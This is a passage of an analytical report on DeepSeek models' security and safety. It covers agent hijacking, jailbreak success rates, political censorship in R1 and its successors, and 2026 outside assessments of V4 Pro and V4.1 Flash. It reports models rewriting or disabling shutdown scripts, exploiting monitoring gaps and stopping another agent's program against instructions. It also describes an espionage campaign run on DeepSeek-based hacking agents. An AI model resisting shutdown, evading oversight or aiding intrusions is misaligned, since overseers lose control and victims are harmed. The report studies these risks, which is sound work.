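Repeated attempts would also narrow the relative gap. Suppose an attacker sends an agent five emails, each with the success rates reported for two-factor codes, and the attempts are independent. At least one would succeed 90% of the time against R1 and 18% of the time against the American models. R1 would still be far worse, but the ratio would fall from nine to five, and most people would consider an 18% chance of losing control of an account unacceptable. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

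The choice of attack can also change how models compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recorded fewer unsafe responses from three models, including Google's Gemma 4, when requests included jailbreaks than when they didn't. Those attacks evidently triggered the models' safeguards more often than they bypassed them. MLCommons also warns that its lower overall figure doesn't show an improvement on the previous edition, because it had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judges. CAISI's 94% and Cisco's 100% likewise come from different tests, so they can't show that R1-0528 was slightly safer than the original R1. The comparison is sounder within CAISI's own test, where R1-0528 was the most secure DeepSeek model.

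None of this covers an attacker who alters the weights. CAISI acknowledged this limit in its report on GLM-5.2, and it applies to gpt-oss as much as to R1. But training an open-weight model to resist hijacking still protects the users of agents, because they don't want to remove the protection.

Hijacking may therefore be the more important of CAISI's two security findings for most people. Someone planning a scam can turn to another model if one refuses, but switching models doesn't help a user whose agent has already given away a login code. The number of people exposed was also growing. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. According to TechRepublic, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. NIST doesn't report how many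 of these users were running agents.

### A test within a week of release

The government may have known about R1's weaknesses long before September. In the Just Security essay, a former State Department official who led the department's work on AI diplomacy recalls seeing CAISI test R1 "within a week of its release". The results then "languish[ed] internally for months", the official writes, because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do.

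R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so a test within a week would have taken place by 27 January, the day Kela announced its jailbreaks. The government's public report appeared 253 days after R1's release, or about eight months after the test the official describes. Cisco and Enkrypt AI published their results 11 days after the release. DeepSeek's own safety results in *Nature* also came out slightly before the government's.

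This account of slow government testing is one official's recollection, and it suits the essay's argument for tougher measures against Chinese AI companies and an annual CAISI budget of $60 million. The official gives no scores and doesn't describe what CAISI tested. CAISI didn't yet have that name in January 2025, but this is a natural slip for someone writing a year and a half later.

The account also doesn't mean that the government suppressed the results permanently. R1 was one of the three DeepSeek models in the September report, so CAISI may have included some of its early findings there. The report must also have drawn on later tests, because R1-0528 appeared in May and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 or gpt-oss until August. Some of the delay may reflect a decision to run a larger evaluation with newer models.

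If the account is accurate, the delay was harmful. In early 2025, businesses were deciding whether to build on R1, but most of the published figures on its resistance to attack came from companies that sold protection against such attacks, and the most alarming remarks came from Anthropic, a competitor. A short government report in February, even one without a comparison to American models, would have given businesses a source with no product to sell. It could also have warned people who had already downloaded R1 not to connect it to an email account without further protection.

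## Political censorship in R1 and its successors

NIST reported that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. Political censorship is a different fault from weak resistance to misuse, but the fact that DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid Tiananmen Square suggests that it knew how to train refusals.

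### Refusals, slogans and deleted chats

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 in English to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 replied that it could not answer and that it was designed to be helpful and harmless. When they asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 gave a stock answer, a paragraph of official positions that included the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". Among 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, it gave a stock answer to 97.3% and refused 2.7%.

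In all of these cases, R1 left its reasoning empty. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the 70B distilled version and called it "thought suppression". It occurred in 96% of the refusals examined, but also in some short answers to harmless questions. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning therefore makes a refusal more likely but rarely causes one on its own.

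R1 sometimes reasons about a subject but leaves it out of the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, collected 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each one. For 72 topics (11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. This did not happen with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

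Four of the 646 requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned nothing. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that in their manual tests the chat service also shut down and deleted whole conversations and censored user accounts.

| Form | What the user sees | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, usually with no reasoning | Weights |
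| Stock official answer | A confident statement of the government's position | Weights |
| Answer that drops the subject | Reasoning about the topic, then an answer about something else | Unclear, because the test used DeepSeek's API |
| Error or blank reply | No answer | Service, certainly for the error message |
| Deleted conversation | The exchange disappears | Service |

False answers may be the form of censorship that is hardest for users to detect. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of DeepSeek's answers to political questions to be completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model, which they don't name, described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

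### What the weights contain

Naseh and colleagues ran R1's weights without DeepSeek's filter, and the censorship remained.

The first step was to find questions that only a politically censored model would refuse. An existing public set of 1,156 questions was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful and merely mentioned China. Promptfoo, an AI security firm, seems to have used this set in an early test of DeepSeek that The Washington Times (2025) reported, so the test results probably mix political censorship with ordinary safety refusals.

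Naseh and colleagues instead drew up 96 categories from 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on these 10,030 prompts is 100% by construction. A better measure comes from 2,880 new questions, 30 per category, which they did not select in this way. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The categories are all taboo subjects, so the results don't show how R1 handles Chinese politics in general.

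Naseh and colleagues translated 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored into other languages. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4% of the English originals. Using prompts that R1 had already censored exaggerates the gap between the two models, but the gap is very large. Both were built from the same base model, so shared training data can't explain most of the difference. R1's censorship probably came mainly from its later training.

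The evidence on the distilled models conflicts. Naseh and colleagues found that all six censored less than 0.4% of the prompts, but Rager and colleagues found that the 70B version refused questions in every category of CCP-sensitive topics they listed. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of detecting refusals, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a wide disagreement.

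Not every Chinese developer put its censorship in the weights. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts. The model was much stricter on its official website, so Alibaba's service must have added most of that censorship.

DeepSeek's service also adds some censorship. Weights can only produce text, so the "Content Exists Risk" errors must have come from the API. Qiu and colleagues' low overall rate could understate R1's censorship of the other topics, because they counted an answer as censored only if every key word had disappeared. A slogan about Taiwan that used the word "Taiwan" would pass. They suggest that earlier researchers found more censorship because those researchers had tested distilled models with stricter moderation, but Naseh and colleagues found heavy censorship in the full R1 and almost none in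 the distilled models.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to infer what R1 would have said without censorship. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answer. This is weaker evidence, because the two models may simply prefer different words.

### Stricter in Chinese

R1's May 2025 update, R1-0528, was much more heavily censored in Chinese than the original. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) draws on tests by SpeechMap, a non-profit that put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model classified each answer as complete, evasive or a refusal. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the original R1 to 30% and R1-0528 to 2% (one question). Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasive, and often consisted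 of official slogans.

In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1, though not on every topic. For example, both versions described Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian-administered territory, as historically Chinese. R1-0528's answers also differed between languages on questions unrelated to China. When China Media Project asked about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model answered in detail in English, but in Chinese it replied that China doesn't comment on US domestic affairs.

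China Media Project attributes the change to government pressure after DeepSeek's sudden success. DeepSeek's chief executive attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of the month 72 local governments were adapting the company's models for public services. The timing fits this explanation but is circumstantial evidence, and China Media Project doesn't cite an instruction to DeepSeek.

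CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found a similar effect in answers to questions about human rights, opposition or minorities in other countries. Moonshot AI's Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the other country altogether. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, which tested models from ten companies, also found subtle guidance on subjects well beyond the well-known taboos, such as religion and culture.

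### How CAISI counts official narratives

CAISI measures something narrower than censorship as a whole. Daily Security Review reports that it asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. As a formula, this would be

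score = 100 × (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ / kᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, kᵢ is the number of talking points that CAISI looks for in answers to question i, and aᵢ is the number that the model's answer endorses. If CAISI looks for four talking points in an answer about Taiwan and finds one, that answer scores 25%.

TechRepublic reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. The American models scored 2% to 3%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference. TechRepublic describes the figures as shares of responses, but on NIST's definition a score of 12% could mean that one answer in eight endorsed every talking point or that every answer endorsed one in eight of them.

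The definition also doesn't count refusals, so a model that refused every question would score zero, although few people would call it uncensored. CAISI looks only for the Chinese government's narratives, so the test can't show whether American models favour those of their own government.

In November 2025, CAISI applied the measure to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released that month. The model aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored about the same in Chinese.

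CAISI expanded both the questions and the list of talking points between its reports on V3.1 and Kimi, so their scores of 12% and 26% don't show that Kimi was twice as censored. An answer that endorses one of four talking points scores 25%, but if CAISI added a fifth that the same answer also endorses, the score would rise to 40% without any change in the model. Kimi can be compared with R1-0528 because CAISI scored both on the expanded set.

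### Retraining R1 to answer

Perplexity tried to remove the censorship in early 2025 with R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. According to eWeek, experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, and Perplexity trained R1 1776 to answer questions about them. Naseh and colleagues put the training set at 40,000 prompts in several languages. In one example, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation such as export bans.

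Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity reports that the model stayed uncensored and matched R1's scores in mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues also found no censored answers among 10,030 responses to their own prompts.

R1 1776's answers weren't necessarily accurate. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and compared its answers with those the original R1 gave once its censorship was bypassed. Two AI judges rated the original more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. R1 1776 had, for instance, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges could be wrong too, but the comparison suggests that R1 already contained the suppressed knowledge and that retraining may have damaged some of it.

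The censorship could also return when the model was compressed. Operators often store a model's weights at lower precision (quantisation) to make it cheaper to run. Rager and colleagues found that the 70B version of R1 1776 answered questions on CCP-sensitive topics at full precision, but the 8-bit version refused ten groups of them. Perplexity had developed the model at full precision but offered customers the compressed version, which it fixed by 8 April 2025. (Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's service for their test, so they presumably ran it after the fix.) The retraining had evidently suppressed the censorship without removing it completely, so a company that tests only the uncompressed model would miss it.

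### Worse code for Tibet

Political training may also affect answers to questions that aren't political. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the cybersecurity company gave R1 50 programming tasks, adding irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of these details and ran every prompt five times, for 30,250 answers from each model. It ran R1 from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's service could not have affected R1's answers.

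Without trigger words in the prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

Each combination produced 250 answers, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence for a result that may be the most striking of 121 combinations. CrowdStrike provides better evidence by reporting statistically significant effects for several politically related triggers, though it published few of the figures.

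An AI judge rated the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human annotator 91% of the time about which code was vulnerable. If the errors in the other 9% were equally common with and without trigger words, they would make the eight-point difference look smaller rather than create it.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Unlike in Naseh's examples, R1 first reasoned in detail, often planning the whole program, and refused only in its final answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

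CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code for particular groups, but says it can't determine the cause. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread to the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The theory is plausible but untested. Repeating the experiment on R1 1776 could show whether removing the censorship also removed the difference.

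The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classified CrowdStrike's early findings as an AI incident because insecure code could cause harm. CrowdStrike's evidence comes from an experiment, not from an attack on an organisation.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the articles that matter most here:

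- **Article 4** requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.
- **Article 17** requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they open to the public.
- **Article 21** refers violations to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, for punishment.

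The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules. According to official statistics, 238 services registered in 2024. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused heavily on how models answered politically sensitive questions. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign requiring companies to improve their blocking of political and pornographic content.

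Pan and Xu tested whether the rules explain the censorship by putting 145 political questions to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and GPT-4o refused none. Pan and Xu don't specify which DeepSeek model they used. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese training data were partly responsible. But the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or a general tendency to refuse can't fully explain the gap.

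ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the rules took effect, refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the other three. Pan and Xu acknowledge that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate, and they don't claim to have shown that the rules cause the censorship.

Even if the rules do cause the censorship, they may not have required DeepSeek to censor the weights. Article 17 applies to services, and Alibaba released QwQ's weights almost uncensored while restricting the model on its website. DeepSeek may have wanted extra protection, or found it simpler to run and publish the same model.

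### Whether DeepSeek could have trained other refusals

R1's censorship suggests that DeepSeek could train refusals when it had to, and that its weak safeguards were therefore a choice. In English, R1 censored over 90% of the direct questions in most of Naseh's political categories, but it gave unsafe answers to 62% of the direct harmful requests in Ying and colleagues' test. The contrast would be smaller on SpeechMap's questions, on which R1-0528 was relatively open in English, but DeepSeek clearly knew how to make a model avoid a subject.

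The censorship also needn't have required much training data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on three reasoning tests changed by only a few points. With ten, it censored 82% of its responses, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence.

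R1-0528 is perhaps the best evidence that DeepSeek gave political censorship a higher priority than refusing malicious requests. Between January and May, complete answers to SpeechMap's Chinese questions fell from 30% to 2%. Yet CAISI found that the updated model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. DeepSeek had to satisfy a regulator whose audits reportedly concentrated on politics. The regulator could presumably have pressed just as hard on help with crime, since the rules also forbid illegal content.

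Political questions are easier to refuse than harmful requests. A model can recognise many of them from a name or a place and answer them all with the same slogan. Harmful requests are much more varied and often resemble legitimate ones. A criminal and a company training its staff may both want a convincing phishing email, and a model that refuses both becomes less useful.

Mistakes about politics may also do a developer less harm. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. That refusal is absurd but won't drive away many programmers, whereas frequent refusals of ordinary security work might. In Naseh's experiment, adding more Taiwan examples made the small Qwen model censor other political topics and skip its reasoning on science questions. The effects of crude training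 against harmful requests could spread beyond their target in the same way.

R1's censorship works mainly on people who aren't trying to defeat it. Someone who asks an ordinary question about Taiwan gets a slogan, and a regulator who audits the model with ordinary questions will probably be satisfied. When Naseh and colleagues used a simple jailbreak, R1 gave full answers to about 98% of the prompts it had censored. The censorship is therefore further evidence that DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse direct requests more often, but it doesn't show that those refusals would have withstood a determined attacker, since the company hadn't managed that even for the subjects its government cared about most.

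## DeepSeek V4 and V4.1: what changed in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, its new flagship model, on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. The finished version, V4 Pro 0813, came out on 13 August, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek also sells a cheaper line called Flash. It began testing a redesigned V4.1 Flash in September, according to Liu's *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* (2026).

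Outside groups tested different versions of these models, so a result for one version may not hold for the others. CAISI and the research group FAR.AI tested the April preview of V4 Pro. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested the August version. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested V4.1 Flash in October.

### Eight months behind

CAISI published its evaluation of the preview on 1 May. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

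To get a figure in months, CAISI first had to combine many benchmarks into one score. It used a form of item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

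CAISI then scored the models' capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 75%. Among earlier American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

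The table gives CAISI's results on seven of the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro. The other two were also mathematics tests, and all three models scored at least 94% on both.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
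| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro lagged mostly in hacking, program translation and abstract reasoning, but it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. The eight-month figure therefore averages very different gaps, and a different choice of fields would have produced a different number. CAISI did, however, commit to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results.

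DeepSeek's own estimate was lower. Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who quotes DeepSeek's technical report as putting V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI thought the benchmarks in that report made V4 Pro look about level with models only two months old. Two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public. A model can do unusually well on public benchmarks if its developer has concentrated on similar tasks or if the questions have leaked into its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

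R1 matched o1 in mathematics within seven weeks, and V4 Pro was also close to the frontier in mathematics, so the change from seven weeks to eight months doesn't show that DeepSeek had lost ground. On SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI has published results for both years, DeepSeek's score rose from 55% for V3.1 to 74% for V4 Pro, while the best American score rose from 67% to 81%. If CAISI kept its settings the same, DeepSeek narrowed the gap from 12 points to seven.

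### No safety results in May

CAISI reported only V4 Pro's capabilities and costs, not jailbreak, hijacking or censorship results, so there is no government figure to compare with R1-0528's 94%.

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 doesn't seem to include safety results either. CAISI and McGuire both discuss the report's reasoning and agent benchmarks, and neither mentions a test of refusals. This evidence is indirect, since both were writing about capability. If DeepSeek did leave safety out, cost is a poor excuse, because the company already had the questions and jailbreaks from its tests of R1. Running them again on V4 Pro would have allowed a direct comparison with R1.

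In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on the preview, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98% to 100% of requests under attack. They used DeepSeek's own API, so the usual explanation, that downloaded copies lack a filter, doesn't apply. DeepSeek either ran no effective filter on its API or ran one that the attacks got past.

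### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the kind of outside safety assessment that R1 lacked. It appeared on 26 November, 105 days after the August version of the model was released. DeepSeek took 240 days to publish its own safety results for R1.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI says it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek "did not review, revise, or veto the findings". The two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the outcome.

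These terms rule out the most direct kinds of interference, but Concordia AI is still not a disinterested party, because consultancies want repeat business. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia AI also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, and that in September it worked with Z.ai, another Chinese developer, on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Cheng Yuan, who co-wrote the assessment, told the South China Morning Post that third-party independence is essential for trust in such results, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Several of the findings are embarrassing for DeepSeek, which is some evidence that the independence safeguards worked.

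Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 in five areas where advanced AI could do serious harm: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It compared the model with the April preview, two other Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The methods included standard benchmarks and red teaming, and the testers ran the model with and without additional guardrails.

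All of this was black-box testing, in which the testers sent requests through an API and studied the responses without examining the model's weights. Running V4 Pro both ways shows how much its guardrails contribute, but Concordia AI couldn't do the same for GPT 5.6 Sol because it is available only through a service.

Concordia AI assessed what dangerous things the model could do separately from how readily it would do them. The table gives the main findings for each.

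| Area | Main finding | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | It can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities | It can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on selected tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences | The comparison with humans covers only some benchmarks |
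| Chemistry | It has substantial knowledge | Other tested models did better in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | It avoids harmful persuasion far more often than the April preview, and its covert attempts are easier to spot | It still avoids harmful persuasion clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to stay running | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

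In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Concordia AI considered cyberattacks and biology the main misuse concerns. Anthropic found something similar with R1, which rarely refused questions about biological weapons but scored badly on designing dangerous pathogens. A model behind the frontier is less useful to an attacker, but only until its developer catches up. V4 Pro had already beaten human baselines on some biological tests.

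### How the August model held up under attack

Concordia AI also used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. These jailbreaks lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

For instance, a model that scored 90 when asked directly would score between 25 and 50 under attack. If both ranges use the same scale and the falls describe the model without guardrails, then in the area where guardrails helped least, they restored 18.2 points of a fall of at least 40, leaving a loss of about 22 points or more. On the same assumptions, the 47.3 points they restored in biology could have cancelled a 40-point fall completely or left about 18 points of a 65-point one.

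In DeepSeek's own test of R1, unsafe answers rose by 60.7 points under attack, which is within the range Concordia AI found for V4 Pro. The comparison is unfavorable to V4 Pro because Concordia AI used adaptive attacks, which are usually harder to resist than the fixed collection of jailbreaks DeepSeek used. V4 Pro may also have started from a higher score. Still, these figures give no evidence that DeepSeek solved the problem in the nineteen months between the two models.

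The guardrail results make DeepSeek's earlier claims for its filter look optimistic. With R1, the filter had cut the rate of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions by more than 80 percentage points. Concordia AI measured a reduction of less than 50 points in its best case. It may have tested different guardrails, but the smaller reduction is what one would expect if adaptive attackers can get around a filter that stops known jailbreaks.

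Guardrails also affected the model's behaviour as an agent. With them, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 12% of relevant cases instead of 40%.

Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than the April preview but could still be risky to deploy, especially without guardrails. It found that, with guardrails on, the model performed at least as well on safety as the comparable open-weight models. That claim covers GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 but not GPT 5.6 Sol, so the assessment doesn't show that DeepSeek had closed its safeguard gap with the leading American developers.

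Concordia AI disclosed several factors that could have distorted its results, including that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly on benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for misconduct by agents. A model that notices a test might behave better than it would in normal use. It might also treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle and remove it more readily than it would on a real system. The 40% and 12% figures could therefore be too high or too low.

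Tests of dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model that refuses a difficult chemistry question, because it gets no marks even if it knows the answer. They can overestimate a model that finds the answer online or exploits a fault in the test software. Concordia AI checked its logs for both problems. It found that V4 Pro had some tendency to look for such shortcuts, but that few exact ones were available. It also checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the model's training data.

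Black-box testing can't show what happens when someone retrains the weights.

### V4.1 Flash and the shutdown tests

Fangcun AI's independent tests appeared shortly before Concordia AI's. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story, reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no money, free computing or special access. The group, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, used the public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released the version in question, V4.1 Flash-1017, on 17 October, so the earlier runs presumably tested older models for comparison.

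Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations to test whether an agent built on V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several, including those involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. But when it was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

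An operator can therefore prevent most of this behaviour with one instruction, but an operator who doesn't think to add it gets the higher rate. Instructions didn't always work, and during one long task the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory despite being told not to interfere. Fangcun AI also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

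The 39% is almost the same as Concordia AI's 40%, but the two groups tested different models, so neither figure confirms the other. Like Concordia AI, Fangcun AI warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that V4.1 Flash approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun AI's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the group had not found safety problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to draw attention to problems that large models share. His claim is plausible, but the 39% figure can't confirm it without results from the same test on other companies' models.

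It isn't clear what made V4.1 Flash safer than its predecessors. In its model card, DeepSeek attributes all the substantive changes in the later stages of training to new data, mainly many automatically generated agent tasks, and mentions no change in method. This kind of training could also encourage the behaviour that worried Fangcun AI. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, pointed out that a model can discover unexpected strategies through reinforcement learning, some of which cross boundaries that people have set. If the reward depends on finishing the task, a shutdown would stop the model from earning it. Nobody has tested this explanation on DeepSeek's models.

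### DeepSeek in a hacking campaign

On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described real attackers using a DeepSeek model. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group it links to China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and that a single control server directed attacks on targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. Those targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations.

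CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, but Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives a figure of 140 compromised targets. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that the larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Neither the victims nor any government had publicly confirmed the account by early November, according to Bot Mutiny, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

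ARTEX, the software the attackers used, connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the attackers ran it mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person stayed in charge and gave the agents instructions in Mandarin.

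The model seems to have contributed mainly speed and breadth. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker working by hand might enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike judged that the agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel" and changed approach when one failed, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. One operator could therefore try more methods against more targets. This is consistent with Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro could help an attacker but couldn't complete an attack alone.

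DeepSeek's low prices may have mattered too. The planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the prices CAISI listed for V4 Pro in May, that much input would cost about $2,400 if the service processed all of it afresh, or about $20 if it reused stored results for all of it. The real cost would fall between the two, and would be closer to $20 if the agents repeatedly reread the same material. These figures are only illustrative, because DeepSeek raised its prices in August and accounts of the campaign don't include the model version.

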